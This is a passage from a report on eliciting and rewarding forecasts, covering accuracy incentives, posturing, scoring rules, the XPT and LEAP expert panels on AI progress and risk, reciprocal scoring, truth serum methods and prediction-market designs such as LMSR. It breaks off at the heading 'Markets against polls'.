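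### Effort

In its first year, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned participants to work alone, see the crowd's forecasts or work in teams, and part of each group received training. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The project paid active participants a flat fee, so these gains didn't depend on paying for accuracy, although participants could see their scores and a leaderboard. But training and teamwork also provide skills and information, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from effort.

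In a later experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their results, for using good methods, for both or for neither. Forecasters accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for methods, and the difference grew over time, although earlier research had suggested that a focus on outcomes tends to harm judgment. The methods group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

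*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis supervised by Philip Tetlock, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasts of AGI and of human extinction have both features.

Paying people for accuracy can also help, at least among members of the public. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public. Those paid for accuracy on short-term questions did better than those who weren't.

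Some psychologists argue that payment weakens people's interest in a task for its own sake. In their paper on judging existential risk, Karger and colleagues side with research suggesting that rewards strengthen this interest when people see them as recognition for achievement. If so, a public ranking may motivate a well-paid AI researcher more than a small payment would.

### Posturing

The best evidence on posturing comes from American politics. Supporters of the two main parties often disagree about plain facts, such as whether the budget deficit rose under a particular president. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues tested whether these supporters believed the answers they gave. In the first experiment, small rewards for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. In the second, paying for correct answers cut the gap by about 60%, and also paying a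 smaller amount for "don't know" brought the total cut to about 80%.

If a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 25 cents, someone who cares only about money should answer only if they are more than 25% sure of being right. Many partisans took the smaller payment, which shows how unsure they were, so at least part of the original gap came from confident-sounding guesses.

Markus Prior and colleagues ran a similar test in the same year, using two nationally representative surveys about the state of the economy. They offered some people money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both narrowed the gap between the parties. The appeal involved no money, so payment can't have been the only thing that changed people's answers.

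These experiments may not show what respondents believe, because a paid respondent may give the answer she thinks the researchers will mark as correct, even if she doubts it. The experiments also asked about past facts, which researchers could check immediately. A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be checked for years, so a promise of payment may do much less to discourage exaggeration.

### Misreading the payment rule

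A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if people understand or trust it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, which economists regard as one of the best available. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the paper that introduced it, describes a lottery in which a forecaster wins the larger of two fixed prizes if her error is smaller than a random number, and the smaller prize otherwise. With squared errors, her chance of winning the larger prize is 1 minus her Brier score, so honesty is her best strategy whether or not she likes taking risks.

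Suppose she knows that the right probability is 20%.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Raising a forecast from 20% to 30% gains 15 percentage points if the event happens and loses only 5 if it doesn't. That looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that the event probably won't happen. Someone who gave both outcomes equal weight would report 50%.

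The researchers gave participants in the experiment the information needed to know the right probability, so any other report was a mistake or a lie. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), more than 40% of reports were wrong when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. The wrong reports were too close to 50%. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives, and gradually releasing those details made them less truthful.

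Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly between the lotteries that the rule creates. Most didn't choose the one that is best in theory, which suggests they misjudged the incentives. A *Replication Report* on the study confirmed the bias towards the centre, but it used the original data, so it doesn't show that the result would hold with new participants. Superforecasters, who have seen hundreds of their own Brier scores, may be much less prone to this bias.

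For rare events, even a large exaggeration barely lowers a forecaster's expected winnings. Under this rule, someone who believes the chance of a disaster is 0.4% but reports 3% lowers her chance of winning the larger prize by about 0.068 percentage points. If that prize is worth $1,000 more than the smaller one, her expected loss is about 68 cents. An organiser could tell participants that honest answers give them the best chance of the larger prize and put the formula in an appendix.

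### What the XPT paid for, and how little views moved

The XPT gave prizes for persuasion as well as for accurate short-term forecasts. Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

The tournament's best-known numbers, its published estimates of extinction risk, come mainly from forecasts that were not rewarded for accuracy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that on long-run questions about existential risk, participants first gave their own forecast without any incentive, and could then earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

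Four months of debate changed those answers somewhat. The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 |
| End of tournament | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but fell by only 18% in log odds. It narrowed only because the experts became less worried, as the superforecasters moved slightly away from them.

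Even the experts' shift may not reflect persuasion. Karger notes that news at the time could have reassured them, and that the result is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which they weren't after months of discussion. The median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried experts were more likely to drop out. A reader commenting on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

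Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, gave practical explanations for the lack of agreement in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (McCluskey, 2023). He paid little attention to the rewards for influential comments and thought the incentives overall were weak. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks. The discussion covered 59 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

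Others who commented on the institute's announcement had similar complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. This person had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, many of whose notes seemed hasty. Another wanted live calls because they found long comment threads a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects.

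Better discussion might not have been enough, though. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Karger says that the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The two groups spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly understood each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged. The organisers also looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring the two sides together, but estimated that the best one would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average by 2030.

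One reason may be that people were unlikely to be proved wrong. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. This fits what the accountability experiments found. But the same pattern would also appear if everyone were honest, because people who expect very different long-term futures can still have similar expectations for the next two years.

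*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that bad incentives are unlikely to explain the low estimates of AI risk. Most of the money was for other things, and someone hoping to gain credit by 2100 would have little reason to choose 0.4% over 3%. The institute also asked a few participants again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and most hadn't changed their minds. The argument about incentives addresses deliberate distortion, but it also means that nobody had much financial reason to work out whether the right figure was 0.4% or 3%.

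Tournaments may change people's attitudes more than their forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that people who took part in forecasting tournaments became more moderate in their political attitudes and saw their opponents as more moderate too. The XPT's results are compatible with this finding, because people can become less hostile to the other side, and less sure of themselves, without changing their estimate of a particular risk.

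Agreement doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. The XPT's AI experts cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run from $10 billion to $180 million during the persuasion stages, which brought them much closer to the superforecasters. McCluskey, whose own forecast for 2030 was $12 billion, noted in 2023 that one estimate for a single forthcoming model was already as high as $150 million. Debate seems to have moved the better-informed group in the wrong direction on this question.

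### Company leaders and expert panels

The main surveys of AI experts offer little reward for accurate long-term forecasts. AI Impacts offered researchers $50 for completing its 2023 survey, whatever they answered. The XPT paid for accuracy only on its shorter-term questions, and nobody can score most of LEAP's forecasts yet.

Heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than these panels do. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 23% to the rapid scenario for 2030, which is the one closest to some of those claims. In 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was still 2050.

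An obvious explanation is that company leaders gain from predicting fast progress, because it helps them attract investors and staff, and they lose little if they are wrong. Paying them for accuracy would hardly change this. Suppose a leader privately gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance but says 60% in public. If the leader were paid $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, the exaggeration would cost $90 on average, which is trivial for a company raising billions of dollars.

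Yet financial interest alone doesn't seem to produce early dates. LEAP includes technical staff at leading AI companies, many of whom presumably own shares in them. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. But company staff may answer a survey more frankly than their bosses speak in public, so the bosses may still be posturing.

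The same finding casts some doubt on the idea that leaders simply know more. They see unreleased models, but so do many of their staff. Private knowledge could still explain part of the gap, because LEAP's industry group also includes people who don't work on the newest models. Experts in general expect faster progress than the public does. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. This could be because people closer to AI know more about it, or because people who expect a lot from AI choose to work on it.

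Much of the gap could come from selection, even if everyone reports their beliefs honestly. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to found or run an AI company. The comparison is also between a handful of leaders and the middle of a panel of 339, which includes many optimists. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%.

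The panels also depend on who agrees to join. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they preferred to spend the time reducing those risks. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, and doubted that the tournament offered enough money or prestige to attract the best people.

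Differences in wording could explain the whole gap between the leaders and LEAP. The leaders' dates are about 20 to 25 years earlier than LEAP's. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date by 69 years. "Human-level AI" in a speech or interview may also mean something much easier to achieve than AGI as LEAP defines it. And a leader who says it could arrive by 2027 may not be giving a median.

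The way a survey asks for probabilities can change the answers far more than payment did in any of these experiments. In a public survey linked to the XPT, people gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After seeing the probabilities of some rare events, the same people gave a median estimate of one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number on the list. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

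Selection and wording are therefore the better-supported explanations, but incentives may also have an effect. AI Impacts, the XPT and LEAP haven't reported comparing AI experts randomly assigned to be paid for accuracy with others paid a flat fee, so their results can't isolate the effect of incentives.

### An experiment that could separate the effects

Organisers could randomly divide a panel of AI experts into four groups and ask them all the same questions, with answers due within a year. Everyone would receive a basic fee.

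| Group | What the experts receive in addition | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Starting point for the other groups |
| B | A written appeal to be accurate | If answers differ from A's but take no longer, A was probably posturing |
| C | Payment by a proper score, with an assurance that honesty pays best | If C spends longer than B and is more accurate, payment increased effort |
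| D | The same payment, with the full formula | If answers are closer to 50% than C's, the formula caused distortion |

A panel of LEAP's size could be large enough. If experts' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, organisers would need about 140 people per group, or 560 across four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two groups. They could halve this by also scoring everyone on an earlier set of questions. If scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.7, about 72 people per group would be enough, or 290 in total.

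To study public posturing, organisers could also randomly choose whose forecasts to publish under their names. If company staff predict faster progress than academics only when their names are attached, the difference probably comes from what they want others to hear. The experiment couldn't include enough company leaders to test them directly, but it would show whether people with similar knowledge and financial interests forecast differently in public.

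## How can forecasts be rewarded when the outcome is decades away?

A prize that organisers pay in 2050 gives forecasters little reason to work hard today. Suppose the organisers promise $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score on whether AGI will exist by then. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 10% but reports 20% lowers her expected payment by $10. At 5% interest, $10 in 24 years is worth about $3 now, and she may doubt that the organisers will still be around to pay it. For human extinction, the same promise would encourage dishonest forecasts, because forecasters could collect only if extinction hadn't happened. Anyone who cared only about the money would report 0%.

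Other questions never get an answer. For example, nobody can observe how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy the government didn't adopt. For these questions, researchers have proposed intersubjective resolution, which scores a forecast against what other people say instead of an observed outcome.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method that works as follows:

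1. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two separate groups.
2. Each person researches the question and submits a forecast, knowing that her pay depends on the other group's answers.
3. The organisers find the median forecast of each group.
4. They pay each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other group's median.

If the other group's median chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, a forecast of 45% has a penalty of 0.0025 and a forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09. The organisers can calculate these penalties within days.

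A forecaster doesn't know what the other group will say. But if its members are skilled and honest, they are trying to estimate the same thing she is, so her own best estimate may also be her best guess of their answer. If so, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by answering dishonestly while everyone else is honest.

Karger and colleagues set this out in a model where each forecaster tries to maximise

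−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the others' forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of her effort e. The number α measures how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Everyone's research produces an independent estimate centred on the truth, with variance 1/e, so more effort makes it more accurate. Her best forecast is

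f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄)/(α + π)

If a forecaster knows only what her own research found, that finding is her best estimate of both θ and f̄, so she reports it. A larger prize also makes more effort worthwhile.

The model assumes that forecasters start with no shared information, which is unrealistic for AI because they all see the same published trends. In the earlier example, ten people each have one private estimate and all see the same public one. An honest forecaster gives the two estimates equal weight. But the other group can see the public estimate and not her private one, so to predict their answers she should give the public one more weight, and they will do the same to predict hers.

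| What forecasters care about | Weight on private estimate | Error variance of the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the truth | 50% | 0.275 |
| The truth and the prize equally | 33% | 0.456 |
| Only the prize, expecting the other group to be honest | 25% | 0.569 |
| Only the prize, expecting the other group to reason likewise | 0% | 1.000 |

In the last row, everybody repeats the public estimate, so the group provides no more information than one member would. Similarly, Karger and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Waggoner and Chen that paying two people to give matching answers brings out what is common knowledge between them. A contest for the closest forecast has the opposite effect, leading people to give extra weight to their private information.

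### How easy answers could win

Even without shared information, honest work is only one of several possible stable outcomes. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

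The researchers add assumptions to rule out the two lower-effort outcomes. They assume that at least one person always does careful research, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. The others can then win only by doing careful research too.

This proof relies on the all-or-nothing prize. If organisers instead pay forecasters by their distance from the other group's median, one conscientious person can't move that median, and the others could still do well by settling on the same easy answer, so most of the group has to be conscientious. It is also doubtful that careful research on AI risk leads people to the same number, since the concerned and sceptical forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together still disagreed widely after 50 to 100 hours.

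In practice, organisers would depend on choosing forecasters carefully and supervising them. Forecasters with good records have less reason to expect bias from each other. Requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions discourages laziness, and keeping the teams anonymous makes it harder for friends on opposing teams to coordinate their answers.

Large teams that share information reduce the temptation to ignore private knowledge. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Secret test results at an AI company are much harder to find. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding them, the whole team misses them about 60% of the time.

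### Two experiments

An earlier study of box-office forecasts used a similar idea with 167 people, but it had no control group. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a larger test in which they randomly assigned members of the public to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. After excluding people who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers, they had 1,284 participants.

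In two of the groups, the five best forecasters won $100 each. The researchers scored one group against the actual outcomes and the other on how close its forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. They told the control group nothing about accuracy and drew five winners at random. The table gives median scores relative to the control group's average, and lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Score for central forecasts | Score for the whole range | Minutes spent |
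|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The two rewarded groups were almost equally accurate on central forecasts, and both clearly beat the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range that people gave, rewarding actual outcomes worked better (p = 0.03). A sizeable difference in the central forecasts is also possible. The average scores, as opposed to the medians, were −0.18 and −0.12, a gap of 0.06, give or take about 0.13.

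The experiment was an easier test of the method than a question about 2050 would be. Participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were competing to get the outcomes right, so good answers still depended on what actually happened. That would not be so if two groups only predicted each other. The instructions also told participants that accuracy was the best way to win, and the outcomes were less than four weeks away.

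The gain over the control group may not come entirely from the scoring either. The researchers told the control group to answer as they would when talking with friends, but offered winners in the other groups a place in future competitions as superforecasters. Rewarding people for matching superforecasters also didn't make them forecast like them. For new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June, their median forecast was about 122,000, close to the control group's 117,000, while the superforecasters' median was about 75,000.

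In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters each predicted the other team's forecasts. In summer 2020, they estimated US COVID-19 deaths, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two packages of policies. They worked for two weeks, the first four days alone.

Although the teams had no contact, they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Together, they expected the most from a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save more than 40,000 lives that year. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low rankings of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave only weak support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues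 suggest this may be because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

Nobody can check the policy forecasts directly, but the forecasts of deaths as things stood were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and forecasters saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The error for 2020 was about twice the expected effect of the best package. The ranking of the policies could still be right, because an error in the total needn't change their order, but the teams' agreement did not reveal the error.

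Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. The other 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The most common reason for misreporting was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

### When both groups share an error

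Suppose the right probability is t and everyone's forecast contains the same bias b. If the groups are large, the other group's median is about t + b. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who notices the mistake and reports t gets a penalty of b², while someone who repeats the mistake gets almost none. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards people for keeping a shared bias, while averaging only leaves it in place.

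Suppose one of the XPT's superforecasters had believed that AI had a 30% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad, and organisers had scored her against a second group with the same median as her own group, 2.3%. She would have received a penalty of 0.077 for honestly reporting 30%, and none for copying the median. When AI won gold, the 30% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.49 and the 2.3% forecast a score of 0.95, where lower is better.

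Real panels can agree this closely and still be wrong. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median forecast for METR's time horizon. If organisers had scored each group against the other, anyone near the median would have scored almost perfectly with a forecast that looked too low within weeks.

In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They call scores based on other people's answers a silver standard, and would trust such scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict measurable outcomes. They propose pairing each long-run question with a second question that asks forecasters to predict the other team's forecast. They expect these predictions to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, because forecasters who get feedback within days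 should take more care than those who wait ten years.

Organisers could test this hypothesis by asking both kinds of question about AI benchmark scores one, three and five years ahead. Any benefit would probably come from extra effort and less noise.

### Answers that are more common than expected

A group's shared error is easier to find if some members recognise it and know that most people disagree with them. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method called Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. For example, organisers could ask 100 experts whether AGI will exist by 2040, and how many of the others will say yes or no.

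| Expert's own answer | Share who give it | Share of yes answers they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 35% |
| No | 60% | 20% |

Each answer gets the score

ln(actual share/average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which is 25% for yes and 74% for no. Saying yes therefore scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and saying no scores ln(0.60/0.74) = −0.20. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

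The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example, those who say yes expect more yes answers than those who say no do. Each person should therefore expect her own answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under this method in a large group whose members would all draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

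Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same information to combine answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. In the example, 40% of the experts said yes, while the ordinary average of their predictions was 26%, so the rule picks yes even though most experts said no. The standard illustration is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered.

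This could correct an error that reciprocal scoring would reinforce, but only if the minority is right. Experts who expect AGI soon may be more common than their colleagues think because they rarely discuss that view at work. Their answer would then be surprisingly popular even if they had no special knowledge. The rule also gives a yes or no answer, and a policymaker usually needs a probability.

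Most evidence for these methods comes from other kinds of questions. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study by Frank and others found that truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested their rule on questions that already had answers, such as ones about state capitals. Neither result shows that the methods improve forecasts of events decades away.

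### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring people against someone who knows more than they do. Forecasters report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, there is some chance that the market closes. The organisers then pay all but a few participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. If that forecast is r, someone who reported q receives

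r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

This is the log score, averaged as if the event had probability r. The forecaster does best by reporting the value she expects r to have on average. Suppose she believes 40%, and thinks later evidence is equally likely to move the forecast to 60% or 20%. The average is still 40%, so her best report is her honest one, which scores −0.67 on average, compared with −0.75 for reporting 60%.

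This method handles private information better than reciprocal scoring. Later forecasters can see a forecaster's report and learn from it, so what she knows can influence the final forecast that determines her pay. But honesty is her best strategy only if she trusts them to use the evidence well. If they all share a false premise, the final forecast will reflect it, and she is better off going along with it.

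*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the name misleading because participants trade only with a market maker, and the design is closer to asking people in turn to predict their peers. The review is more sceptical of a simpler idea, an ordinary prediction market that pays out at its own final price. Such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. A trader who thinks an event has a 10% chance should still buy at 30 cents if she expects others to push the price to 60 cents.

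Researchers who ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate paid traders according to the final prices, because the replications took so long. The market was right about 75% of the outcomes. According to the review, this accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to determine their pay.

### What LEAP's 23% means

LEAP's organisers used a future vote as the reference for their question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, asking panellists what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

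The experts' average answer of 23% for rapid progress is a forecast of a vote share, although the Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as a 23% chance, as did this report above. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, uses an Icelandic volcano to explain the difference. If someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the volcano has erupted again, the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption is now.

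The blogger titotal worked through an example with a panel of 57. One panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 people to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. Her best answer depends on how the organisers score it.

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 298 | 8.3 |
| 21 | 230 | 12.6 |
| 49 | 998 | 27.7 |

Under squared error, which LEAP uses, she should give the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 of 57. That is 37% of the panel, well above her 23% belief. Under absolute error, she should give the more likely number, 13. (titotal's post has slightly different figures, 20 and 11.)

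Working backwards is harder still. If s is the share a panellist reports, s₁ the share she expects if progress is rapid and s₀ the share she expects if it isn't, her chance of rapid progress is

p = (s − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀)

| Expected vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected vote if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
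| 40% | 10% | 43% |
| 86% | 23% | 0% |

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs. Some panellists probably also misread the question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had taken it to mean the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and a footnote in the original report described it in a similar way. On that reading, someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects "rapid" to win the vote 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, should answer 36%.

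The institute's researchers asked about votes because experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so organisers couldn't score a direct forecast of rapid progress. Karger told titotal that the format also helps with forecasters who will say "rapid" whatever happens, because it asks them to predict their peers' votes instead of repeating their own view. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the problem had no large effect on its results. titotal accepted that a problem with one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the report, but considered that question one of the few about AI progress in general. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

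Disagreement about the scenarios supports the institute's first reason. Murphy, speaking personally, said some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI. Waiting for a vote also has an advantage over reciprocal scoring, because by 2030 the panel will have seen five more years of progress and could expose an error that its members share today. But the panellists judging the outcome are also the forecasters, so they can vote for the result they predicted. One vote in a panel of 339 changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points, though a shared reluctance to admit a mistake could change it much more. LEAP's date for AGI depends on a similar vote.

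titotal's solution is to ask panellists directly for the chance of each scenario, even though nobody can score the answer, and to add questions about the panel that organisers can score. One would be the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes, and another the share of the panel that would choose it if progress really were rapid. If organisers also asked for the share that would choose it if progress weren't rapid, they could use the formula above to check each person's vote forecast against the chance she stated. That would mean asking for several more numbers from people who have just read three and a half pages of scenarios.

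## Are prediction markets more accurate than averaged forecasts?

In most tests so far, prediction market prices were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts. Averages that weight the forecasts and extremise them (move the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%) have done about as well as prices or slightly better. A market combines forecasts and rewards them in the same step. Organisers don't need a formula for weighting people, because traders set their own weights when they decide how much money to stake.

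### How a price combines beliefs

Suppose the five people in the opening example each have $100 and trade contracts that pay $1 if the AI system passes its test. A standard model assumes that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their money, so they stake more when they disagree more with the price, but never everything. At price π, a trader with wealth w and belief p then buys this many contracts, or bets against the event if the number is negative:

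w(p − π)/(π(1 − π))

Every bet needs someone on the other side, so these numbers must add up to zero. That gives

price = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The price is the mean belief, weighted by wealth. When each person has $100, the price is 31 cents, the same as the unweighted mean. The outcome then changes how much money each person has for the next question.

| Belief | Money if the system passes | Money if it fails |
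|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 | $138 |
| 10% | $32 | $130 |
| 20% | $65 | $116 |
| 40% | $129 | $87 |
| 80% | $258 | $29 |

If the five held the same beliefs about a second system, the price would be 55 cents after a pass and 20 cents after a failure. That is a large change for a single outcome, and in practice earnings are a noisy measure of skill. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary traders' rankings in one season of the Good Judgment Project had a correlation of only 0.20 with their rankings in the next, compared with 0.38 for people who stated probabilities and received Brier scores.

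A market rewards people who notice a shared error, whereas reciprocal scoring penalises them, but the market corrects the error slowly and only after the first surprising result. Suppose 99 traders give AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad, one gives it 30%, and all have equal wealth. The price is 2.6 cents, so the dissenter barely affects the forecast. When AI wins gold, her share of the money rises from 1% to about 12%. If the same people held the same views on a similar question, the price would now be 5.5 cents.

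### Order books and automated market makers

In a continuous order book, traders post prices at which they are willing to buy or sell. If the best offer to buy is 55 cents and the best offer to sell is 63 cents, no trade happens until someone accepts one of these offers or a better one. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely can buy at 63 cents and expect to gain 7 cents per contract. The Good Judgment Project used the last price before midnight as each day's forecast, which could be out of date on a question that few people traded.

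Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) instead uses an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. In the project's version, each share paid $100 of play money if the event happened. If traders have bought y shares of "yes" and n shares of "no", the price of "yes" is

$100 × e^(y/b)/(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The number b controls how far each trade moves the price, and the project set it at 250. A new question starts at $50. If a trader buys 100 shares of "yes", the price rises as she buys, reaching $59.87, so she pays about $5,497 in total, or just under $55 a share. If the event happens, she receives $10,000 and gains $4,503; otherwise she loses the $5,497.

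These amounts are 25,000 times the change in the price's log score, which improves by 0.180 if the event happens and worsens by 0.220 if it doesn't. The market maker therefore pays each trader for improving the log score. A trader who cares only about her average winnings from this trade does best by moving the price to the probability she believes. This costs the organisers at most 25,000 × ln 2, or $17,329, per question.

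Under this rule, traders need a lot of money to correct the price of a very unlikely event. To move the price from $5 to $1, a trader must risk about $40,200 to gain about $1,030, but the project's traders started with $10,000. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi warn in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that traders short of cash can therefore leave unlikely events overpriced. Such overpricing would be a serious flaw in a market on AI disasters.

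Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an LMSR market or an order-book market. Over 147 questions, the LMSR market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 compared with 0.245 for the order book (p = 0.024). These tournaments used the 0-to-2 Brier scale, on which always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The order book was least accurate on questions with few traders and soon after questions opened.

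### Markets against polls

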